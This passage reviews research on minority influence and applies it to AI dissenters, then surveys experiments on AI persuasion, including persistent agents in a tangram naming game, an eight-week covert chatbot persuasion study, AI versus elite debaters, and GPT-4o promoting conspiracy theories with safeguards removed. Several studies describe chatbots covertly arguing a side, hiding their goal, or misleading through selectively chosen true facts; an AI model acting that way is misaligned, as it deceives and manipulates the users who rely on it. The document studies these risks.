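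Reluctance to side with a minority can even push people away from a view they already hold. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) reports that when the minority sharing their opinion was the Ku Klux Klan, people reinterpreted the question so that their old answer no longer seemed to fit, then moved away from the Klan's position.

The 1994 review found that minorities whom participants perceived as especially consistent were especially influential. This is weaker evidence than the slide experiments, because participants judged the consistency themselves and may have rated a speaker more generously if that speaker had persuaded them. All 97 experiments also predate preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, and small studies with no clear result may be missing from the review because they were never published.

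### The leniency contract

*Indirect Minority Influence* (Alvaro and Crano, 1997) reports some of the clearest individual experiments on indirect change. Alvaro and Crano first surveyed 408 people to find attitudes that went together without people noticing, and found that opinions on gay people serving in the military and on gun control were linked in this way. In the first experiment, 222 participants read a message that argued for banning gay soldiers and attributed this view to a majority, a minority within their own group or a minority outside it.

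Participants' opinions of the ban did not change. But those who thought the message came from a minority of their own group became less favourable to gun control, which the message had not mentioned. They also rated the source more favourably than other participants and argued against the message less. A second experiment, with 78 people, swapped the topics and found the same pattern. In a third, with 66 people, a majority changed opinions on the issue it argued about but not on the related one, and only when participants felt their membership of the group was threatened.

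Alvaro and Crano call their explanation the leniency contract. A group that wants to stay together gives its own dissenters a polite hearing, on the unspoken understanding that nobody will change their mind. In *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research* (2017), they add a view of belief that they trace to Spinoza: people first accept what they hear, and rejecting it afterwards takes effort. Polite listeners don't make that effort, so the arguments remain in their minds and affect linked attitudes, which the understanding doesn't cover.

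This is close to the opposite of Moscovici's explanation, although both predict indirect change. Moscovici thought dissenters have influence because people examine their case unusually hard, whereas Alvaro and Crano thought it was because people examine it unusually gently. The difference matters for whether dissent improves judgment, since hard examination should favour good arguments, while gentle examination lets bad ones through as well.

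The leniency contract could also explain delayed change. Once a related attitude has moved, it fits poorly with the original one. The person can resolve the mismatch by moving the related attitude back or by changing the original to match, which would look like a late response to the dissenter. Crano and Chen (1998) found that the original attitude changed in this way when the indirect change had been large. Alvaro and Crano describe delayed effects of minorities as common but not universal. In experiments by Tafani and colleagues (2003) on how people define drugs, a minority still affected a latent measure ten days later, while a majority had no significant effect then.

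These findings may not apply to an AI dissenter, which is presumably an outsider to the group. Alvaro and Crano think outsiders generally have less influence, because people expect to disagree with them and can dismiss them without much thought. They make an exception for questions with an objectively right answer, where an outsider can serve as a check independent of the group's biases. But Butera and colleagues cite experiments in which outsiders had more influence than insiders, mainly where agreeing with a disreputable insider threatened people's self-image. *No guts, no glory* (2006) found that whether the minority belonged to the participants' group had a negligible effect on persuasion.

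### Holding up against a counter-argument

If people think harder about a minority's message, the opinion they form should be harder to change. Martin, Hewstone and Martin (2003), in *Resistance to persuasive messages*, tested this by giving participants two messages that argued for opposite positions. Participants resisted the second message more when the first had come from a minority than when it had come from a majority. This held whether the first message agreed with their existing views or opposed them. In the experiment where it opposed them, their resistance depended on how much they had thought about the first message. Other groups read only the second message, and comparison with them confirmed that people who had first heard from a minority had resisted it.

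These experiments are probably the best support for Moscovici against his rivals, because neither reluctance to side with a deviant nor a polite, uncritical hearing would make an opinion more durable. Butera and colleagues report that in later work by the same group, attitudes formed under minority influence also lasted longer and predicted behaviour better.

But Martin and Hewstone, in *Majority versus minority influence, message processing and attitude change* (2008), set out a model in which this advantage depends on how much thought the situation already demands. If a topic hardly matters to people, they don't study anyone's arguments and tend to go along with the majority. If it matters a great deal, they study everyone's. They study a minority's arguments more closely than a majority's only when the topic matters moderately. A paid judge whose score depends on being right, as in Michael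 and colleagues' experiment, may study all the arguments closely, in which case the model gives a minority no special advantage.

### Three rival accounts

In 1990 Arie Kruglanski and Diane Mackie argued that a single process of judgment explains both majority and minority influence. In their view, people treat the number who hold an opinion as one piece of evidence among others, much like a speaker's expertise. The best evidence for this view comes from four experiments that Mackie published in 1987. Students heard a recorded discussion of whether the United States should maintain a military balance in the Western hemisphere, with four equally persuasive arguments on each side. Mackie then told them which side most students supported. Those who disagreed with the majority moved towards it on that question and on a related one. The change was still present a week later, and it was associated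 with more thought about the majority's arguments.

According to conversion theory, a minority should have produced those effects. Mackie argued that people expect others to share their opinions, so they are more surprised when a majority disagrees than when a minority does, and surprise makes them think. Martin and Hewstone partly reconciled the two views in 2003. In their experiments, participants read a majority's argument more closely when it went against their own interests, such as an argument for a single European currency. They read a minority's argument more closely when the topic was voluntary euthanasia, where they had nothing personal to lose. These results support conversion theory on some topics, but not its general claim that majorities produce only compliance.

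Latane and Wolf's theory is simpler still, since it holds that majorities have more influence because they have more people. The 1994 review supports this on both direct measures, where majorities had more influence, but not on the indirect ones, where their larger numbers gave them no advantage. The form of the theory's equation is also in doubt. Butera and colleagues cite a 2005 review which found that, except in studies of a very particular kind, a curve in which each extra person adds less influence fitted the data no better than a straight line.

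The sleeper effect explains delayed change by forgetting alone. People at first discount a message from a source they distrust, but over the following weeks they remember the message and forget its source, so the discount disappears. If this explains a minority's late influence, that influence has nothing to do with consistency or re-examination, and any distrusted source could have it, including an AI system. The sleeper effect does not easily explain the immediate indirect change in Alvaro and Crano's experiments, because people had no time to forget the source. It also doesn't explain why opinions changed by a minority should resist counter-arguments better. It is still a serious rival explanation for delayed change on the original question, and researchers could test it by reminding people of the source just before asking them again. The reminder should shrink late change caused by forgetting,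 but not change caused by re-examining the issue.

Dissent may also have a delayed effect by creating doubt. Tormala and colleagues (2007) told students that either 86% or 14% of students at their university supported a new university policy. Students who felt they had resisted the 14% only because it was a minority, and thought this a poor reason, became less certain of their own opinion and easier to persuade later. The same could happen to a person who dismisses an argument only because an AI made it.

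### Five predictions for an AI dissenter

Applying this research to an AI system that argues against a person's beliefs yields five predictions, some with much stronger evidence than others.

1. **An AI dissenter that keeps its position will have more influence than one that wavers.** Of the five, this has the firmest basis, in the slide experiments and the 1994 review. Wood also reports that confident members of discussion groups have more influence whether or not they are accurate, which is a reason to worry about the prediction coming true. It applies only to wavering without a visible reason.

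2. **A lone AI dissenter will move immediate answers less than a majority does.** Conversion theory, social impact theory and the one-process account all expect this, so confirming it would not help to choose between them. A failure would be more informative, because it might mean that people don't treat a lone AI as a minority at all.

3. **An AI that concedes minor points will have more influence than a rigid one.** Mugny's slogans are the main evidence, and there flexibility helped on the questions the texts argued about but not on related ones. Butera and colleagues add that a minority which seems rigid and dogmatic can drive people further from its position, so a rigid AI might do worse than no AI.

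4. **Private, indirect or later effects will exceed immediate public ones.** The evidence is good for indirect effects, mixed for later ones and poor for private answers on the issue itself, where the 1994 review found no more change than in public. An experiment should therefore measure the three separately. If an AI's influence is greatest straight after the conversation, on the very question it argued about, and then fades, it is behaving like ordinary persuasion.

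5. **Influence will depend on people seeing the dissenter as sincere.** Sigall and colleagues (2006) set out two explanations of why consistency works, and they disagree here. On the classical one, it conveys courage and commitment, which an AI following instructions cannot credibly show. *No guts, no glory* gives this some support, because minorities who endured harassment were more persuasive on several measures, though the experiments did not confirm that people examined their case more carefully. On the newer explanation, people usually overlook minorities, and repetition gets them noticed, which should work for an insincere AI too. Research on mock juries suggests that the wording of a disclosure may matter as well. Wood reports that jurors largely disregarded evidence when a judge excluded it as unreliable, but went on using evidence excluded on procedural grounds. Telling people that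 an AI is defending an assigned position may sound to them like a point of procedure.

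## AI agents told to persist in a naming task

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how firmly AI agents kept to their own answers while holding the number of agents constant. As in the slide experiments, people and agents didn't argue for their answers, but only gave them and saw those of their partners. Unlike the blue slides, the shape in this experiment had no correct description, so the results are evidence about how a group settles on a convention, and only indirectly about how people judge facts.

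### The description game

Each group had 24 members. Some were people recruited from Chinese universities, and the rest were agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. In each of 40 rounds, the platform paired the members at random. Both members of a pair saw the same tangram, an abstract figure built from flat geometric pieces, and wrote one English sentence describing it. Each then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents, if any, their group contained.

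The score came from a small language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine between two lists is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the average cosine over all 276 pairs of members, using their sentences from the last round.

| Agents in the group | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from all-human group | Pairs that mix a person and an agent |
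|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 52% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. A few agents help people agree on a human description. At the middle shares, neither side moves far enough towards the other to agree. At 75%, the group agrees again, but on the agents' description. The researchers also measured how far each side moved towards the other's first-round sentences. With three agents, the agents moved further than the people, although with so few agents this could be due to chance. In the three groups with more agents, the people moved further.

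The descriptions changed too. The 12.5% group's lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit", while the 75% group's included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description compares the figure to something real, the 12.5% group averaged 0.80 and the 75% group averaged 0.05.

Part of the dip and recovery comes from the mix of pairs in the average. The agents all ran on one model and wrote similar sentences from the start. In the 75% group, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two agents and only 15 of two people, so the agents' similarity to one another could raise the average by itself. In the middle groups, about half the pairs mix a person and an agent, which would lower the average even if nobody influenced anybody. The mix of pairs can't explain the whole pattern, because people did move towards the agents' descriptions.

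A more serious problem is that, judging by the numbers of participants, each condition had only one group. A few chance pairings early on can push a group towards one description or another, and with one group per condition, we can't distinguish that luck from the effect of the agents. The paper's very small *p*-values don't solve this, because they can only reflect variation among members who had been influencing one another for 40 rounds.

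Some independent evidence suggests that the trouble in the middle groups is real. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), fixed pairs took turns describing tangrams for their partner to pick from a grid. By the last of five blocks, pairs of people chose correctly 93% of the time and pairs of GPT-5 agents almost always, but mixed pairs only about 70% of the time. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", whereas GPT-5 listed shapes. Telling GPT-5 to write short analogies helped, but mixed pairs still did worse than the others.

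### Whose words and whose ideas

Agreement doesn't reveal who shaped the final description, so Chen and colleagues also scored influence. They took each word that appeared in all of the last five rounds, went back to the round where it first appeared, and counted who used it over three rounds from that point. The agents' score for the word is

*s* = (*a*/*p*ₐ) / (*a*/*p*ₐ + *h*/*p*ₕ),

where *a* and *h* are the numbers of uses by agents and by people, and *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ are their shares of the group. A score of 0.5 means that both used the word in proportion to their numbers. Averaging over words, with more weight on common ones, gives the agents' lexical influence. Their conceptual influence comes from the same calculation applied to clusters of sentences that describe the figure in a similar way. The ratio of conceptual to lexical influence, with 0.01 added to each to avoid dividing by zero,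 is the paper's main measure of how deep the agents' influence went.

In an invented group of 8 agents and 16 people, one word and one idea survive. The word is "triangle", which the agents and the people each used 12 times early on. Dividing each count by that side's share of the group gives 36 for the agents and 18 for the people, so the agents score 36/54, or 0.67. The idea is that the figure is a rabbit, which the agents used 4 times and the people 24 times. The same calculation gives 12 and 36, so the agents score 0.25. The idea score divided by the word score is about 0.38, which is low because the agents supplied wording for an idea that came mostly from people. If the group had instead settled on listing the figure's parts, an idea on which the agents scored 0.80, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

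In the real 33.3% group, the agents' lexical score was 0.607. The score corrects for group size, so this means that agents used the surviving words about one and a half times as often per head as people did. Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a third of the group contributing 60.7% of the final words. The ratio of conceptual to lexical score was 0.599, which puts the agents' conceptual score at about 0.36, so people still had more influence on the ideas. The ratio rose to 1.24 at 50% and 1.27 at 75%, where the agents' conceptual score reached its maximum of 1.

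### Persisting and adopting

The key manipulation changed only the agents' instructions, keeping the group at 8 agents and 16 people. Neutral agents were told to earn as many points as they could. Persistent agents had the same goal but were also told to strongly prefer keeping their own wording and sentence structure. They could make small changes for clarity, but were told to avoid a partner's expressions unless these matched their own reading of the image. Adopting agents were told to reuse or imitate their partner's phrasing.

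With persistent agents, agreement was about 0.48, 9.6% lower than with neutral agents, and the ratio rose from 0.599 to 1.304. With adopting agents, agreement did not change significantly and the ratio fell to 0.342.

These persistent agents were consistent over time and, because they were copies of one model, largely consistent with one another. Nobody had assigned them a description to defend, but they were nearly rigid. The fall in agreement therefore fits the finding that rigid human dissenters win less open agreement than flexible ones.

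Chen and colleagues interpret the higher ratio as greater "conceptual dominance", but it is weaker evidence of influence than that phrase suggests, because the ratio also rises when the agents' words catch on less. If their conceptual score had stayed at 0.36, a drop in their lexical score from 0.61 to 0.27 would have produced a ratio of 1.3. Also, an idea counts as part of the final consensus if it appears in each of the last five rounds, whoever uses it. Agents that keep repeating themselves therefore make their own idea qualify, even if no person takes it up. Lower agreement and a higher ratio could occur in a group where the agents and the people each kept their own description. Scoring only the sentences that people wrote at the end would settle whether they had adopted the agents' idea.

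The paper concludes more broadly that agents have the most influence when they accommodate others early and persist later, because accommodating gets their words into circulation and persisting then lets them shape the ideas. Both people and agents in the groups roughly followed this pattern, copying their partners more in the first 20 rounds and repeating themselves more in the last 20. But the agents changed much less than the people did, and they copied less than the people in the early rounds.

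Each instruction applied to all 40 rounds, so the experiment did not test the order of adopting and persisting. The comparison supports the narrower claim that constant persistence reduced agreement, while constant adoption reduced the agents' conceptual influence relative to their lexical influence. Testing the order would require agents that adopt for 20 rounds and then persist, and others that do the reverse, with several groups for each order.

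Chen and colleagues also repeated the neutral 33.3% condition with a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Agreement was 0.725, compared with 0.534 for the larger model, and the ratio was 0.462. They attribute this to the smaller model's inability to keep its descriptions steady, which let people converge among themselves. If so, the smaller model resembles the wavering actors in the slide experiment.

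The high agreement is hard to reconcile with this explanation. More than half the pairs in the group included at least one agent, so agents whose sentences wandered should have lowered the average. The agents more likely ended up near the people's description, which would make them accommodating rather than erratic. Yet the larger model's agents did not raise agreement significantly when told to accommodate. The two models also differ in more than steadiness, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about persistence than changing the instructions does.

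### Partners taken for AI

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds. For each, they guessed whether their partner had been a person or an AI and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Ratings were 0.46 points lower when participants thought the partner was an AI, controlling for the description's length, its similarity to their own and to the group's, and the share of agents. Descriptions closer to the group's average got higher ratings.

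When agents made up 75% of the group, the penalty reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that people resist at first and gradually yield as the pressure to conform grows. But this compares groups with different shares of agents, so it doesn't show anyone's resistance fading over time, and the 75% group had only six people. The experimenters also didn't assign the "AI" labels, so someone may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a geometric description.

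People in the 75% group also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the 12.5% group did. They had moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure and earned money for matching it, so their lower agreement makes the shift look more like compliance than conversion. A better check would be to ask people to describe the figure again, alone and with no reward for matching anyone.

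### Committed minorities

Research on committed minorities shows more clearly how persistence can affect a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs named a pictured face, and each person gained ten cents if the names matched or lost ten if they didn't. Each group also included confederates of the experimenters, who in most groups entered nothing until the others had settled on a name. Then the confederates all began giving the same alternative name and never changed it.

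In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, most people adopted it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% did. The groups in one matched pair differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

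Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 or so encounters. If 21% of a group always give the new name and everyone else gives the old one, the chance that at least 7 of a person's last 12 partners gave the new name is about 0.5%. If 25% always give the new name, the chance is about 1.4%. Each person who switches then gives the new name to others, which makes them more likely to switch too. Above the threshold, people switch to the new name faster than they revert to the old one.

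In this model, the committed members influence the group by repeatedly adding the same name to other agents' memories. The other agents don't consider whether the minority is sincere, brave or right, so its success is no evidence for Moscovici's explanation, in which persistence makes people look again at the subject. The aim of the game was to match other agents, so following a common answer was sensible. On a factual question, though, an answer doesn't become more likely to be true because a quarter of the group was told to repeat it.

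Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes an experiment in which participants chose the penalties for deviating from a norm and set them so high that five of six groups failed to change it.

The threshold varies far more among AI agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, with groups of 24 or 48 agents choosing between two letters as names. One committed agent in 48 could overturn the less favoured letter among Llama 3 agents, while Llama 2 agents gave up their favoured letter only when 16 of 24 were committed to the other. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, it took 5 of 24 to overturn either letter. The committed agents behaved identically in every case, so the differences came from the models and the letters. In later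 simulations, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the threshold for the same two conventions was 3% in one direction and over 63% in the other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), also using simulations, found that committed agents tip a group most easily from its best-connected positions.

Chen and colleagues' persistent agents made up a third of their group, more than the share that tipped every one of Centola and colleagues' groups, yet agreement fell. Differences between the two games could explain this. Chen and colleagues' agents were present from the first round, before there was any convention to overturn, and could still adjust their wording a little. In Centola and colleagues' game, people who held out against a growing minority also lost money every time the names didn't match.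 In Chen and colleagues' game, two partly similar sentences still earned a partial score, so people could keep their rabbit at a smaller cost.

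## Whether AI persuasion grows or fades with time

In the description game, people and AI agents influenced one another for a single session, and no one tested whether the influence on people lasted. Its duration matters for the comparison with human minorities because conversion theory predicts that a persistent dissenter's influence will last or even grow, whereas ordinary persuasion tends to fade. Researchers have followed people for weeks or months after a conversation with an AI, and most of the effects they measured shrank, though by very different amounts.

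### What a standard evaluation can detect

In most persuasion evaluations, participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk with an AI that argues for a set position, and then rate their agreement again. A control group gives both ratings but talks about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for any difference at the start. If both groups start at 50 out of 100, and the persuaded group ends at 63 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 12 points. Comparing the groups removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those from answering the same question twice.

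This design is good for comparing persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

Suppose four participants all rate a statement at 50 before the conversation. The first rises to 60 afterward but is back at 50 within a week. The second stays at 50, thinks it over and reaches 60 a month later. The third keeps the same rating but changes her mind about a related policy. The fourth also stays at 50 but becomes much less sure. The standard evaluation records an effect only for the first participant, so it counts a change that didn't last and misses the changes in the other three.

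The fourth case is realistic, since in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Attitude ratings can also predict behaviour poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and later work by some of the same researchers cites it as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated.

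Developers' safety frameworks have differed on whether to cover persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to rules on how people may use its models. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Before-and-after ratings can't distinguish the two, because a sound reason and an invented statistic may shift a rating equally far.

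### Eight weeks of covert argument

One field experiment seems to show that a chatbot persuades people less by arguing the same side for weeks than by arguing for a few minutes. We would expect the opposite if persistence added to an AI's influence over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

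Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world.

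The tiny average might mean that people heard the covert arguments and were not persuaded, or that they hardly heard any. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. If covert argument works as well as open argument when people receive it, the average would be 0.034 if about 9% of participants (0.034 divided by 0.36) had received one conversation's worth and the rest none. If most people discussed the policy every week, the same 0.034 would mean that persistent covert argument barely works.

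The distinction matters a lot for an assistant that someone consults about politics every day. Counting how often the policy came up in each person's chats would help, but people who often raise a subject probably differ from those who never do. A cleaner test would randomly vary how often the chatbot brought up the policy.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), telling a model to argue for a side greatly increased its influence, while an ordinary informational chat had no detectable effect. But Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found that a model could move opinions without being told to persuade. Some of their 616 participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain one of two opposing stances if it was tenable, and opinions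 moved towards whichever stance it held. When the model had no assigned stance, opinions still moved in the pro-feminist direction. Since these conversations stayed on one topic, the findings make low exposure a somewhat more likely explanation for the eight-week experiment's result.

Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came at the end of the eight weeks. By then, some of the covert arguments were weeks old, and their effects may already have worn off.

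The experiment is a weak test of consistency as Moscovici understood it, because a dissenter's persistence works only if people notice it. They are unlikely to notice it when a chatbot slips in its arguments covertly, even if it always argues for the same side. The experiment also had no inconsistent chatbot for comparison.

### Debaters, canvassers and a recontact months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three of the experiments were about ten UK policy proposals. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals and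 spent about eight paid hours preparing. The human persuaders also included canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
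| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number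 of accurate claims explained 75%.

Thirteen group averages can't prove that making more claims persuades people, and the limit changed both length and speed. Still, the quantity of argument is the best available explanation for the AI's lead. Sounding certain is a poor explanation, because the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both left its lead intact. Every persuader, human or AI, had a position to argue for, so the comparison can't show much about the effect of standing firm. Someone who loses an argument to an AI and attributes the loss to its persistence may instead have been persuaded by the number of claims it made, such as 37 in 14 minutes.

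In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments re-rated the proposals they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

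In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The AI's effect on opinions was small at the recontact and showed no sign of having grown since the conversation. Some people may have moved towards the AI's view later, but if so, many more moved back.

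### Why some effects last longer

In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on UK political opinions remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate each month, only about 1% would remain after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained after five to ten months, and even the bottom of their confidence interval works out at 3%. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the change lasts much longer.

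AI's effect on beliefs in conspiracy theories seems to last far better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence. Participants were nearly as sceptical two months later as they were just after the conversation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) also found a lasting change in opinions on the war in Ukraine.

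| Source | What people reported | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in political beliefs | Up to 21 days | A lasting reduction |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Agreement with political statements | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Walter | Opinions on the war in Ukraine | 1 month | A lasting fall in polarization |
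| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory they had described | 2 months | Nearly all of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with policy proposals | 5–10 months | About 14% of the effect |

Part of the difference is the length of the wait, since nobody knows how sceptical Costello's participants would have been after ten months. The topic probably matters too. A conspiracy theory is a claim of fact, and a person may believe it because of a few specific pieces of evidence. If the AI refutes those, the belief loses its support, and the person may not come across new evidence for some time. By contrast, people continually hear arguments about taxes or immigration from both sides.

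The measures also differ. Costello and colleagues asked about a belief participants had stated in their own words, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked about proposals the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. People may have had no settled opinion on some of these proposals, so their ratings could easily move and drift back. These explanations are plausible but untested. A test would need to use the same AI and the same follow-up date for both kinds of topic.

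In 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which voters rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points in the United States. Lin's team contacted voters again some weeks later, too soon to show whether such a change lasts for most of a year.

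An AI that disputes a conspiracy theory disagrees with the person it is talking to, but it defends what most people and nearly all experts think. The durable change in conspiracy beliefs therefore can't show that a minority's influence lasts, though a believer in minority influence might take it as a sign that people had re-examined the issue.

### True claims and false ones

Debate depends on the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth gives a single AI persuader any advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers checked the theories from the first three experiments and found that about nine in ten were false.

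With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of the model was about as persuasive in both directions. On average, then, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. However, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

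In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing for a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at 11. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead, which lowered belief. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, because it could mislead people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context.

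Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theory considerably when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. Any advantage for the truth therefore came from what the AI would argue, since listeners did little to separate true claims from false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same weakness in their listeners. Whether people felt they had been lied to had almost no relationship with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

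Debate would add an opponent who could expose false claims, which these conversations lacked. The closest they came to this was afterwards, when everyone who had heard the case for a theory talked with another copy of the AI, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than it had started. That is encouraging for debate, although the second AI was honest and had the last word, and participants learned that the first had misled them. Because of the correction, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, and leaving people misinformed for two months to find out would be hard to justify.

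Two other findings are closer to the minority influence research. The conversations changed belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, although Costello and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory changed both belief and posts, while arguments for one often changed belief but had little effect on the posts.

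That gap between the two kinds of conversation may have more to do with caution about posting something false than with conversion, because it was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Research on devil's advocates suggests dissent loses some of its effect when people know it was assigned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested something similar in July 2026. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with 1,500 UK adults, using the same instructions each time. One group received no disclosure, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

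Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. Every participant talked with the persuasive chatbot, so these figures may include a little ordinary drift in opinion, but that doesn't affect the differences between groups. The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

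People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. This supports the prediction that an AI dissenter's influence depends partly on whether people see it as sincere, though half the effect remained. Learning that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal may have made people distrust it for reasons unrelated to sincerity, and the experiment can't separate the effect of learning this from the effect of the rest of the disclosure. The smaller effect also doesn't mean that people judged better, because they discounted the chatbot overall, and it is also a mistake to give a good argument less weight because of who ordered it.

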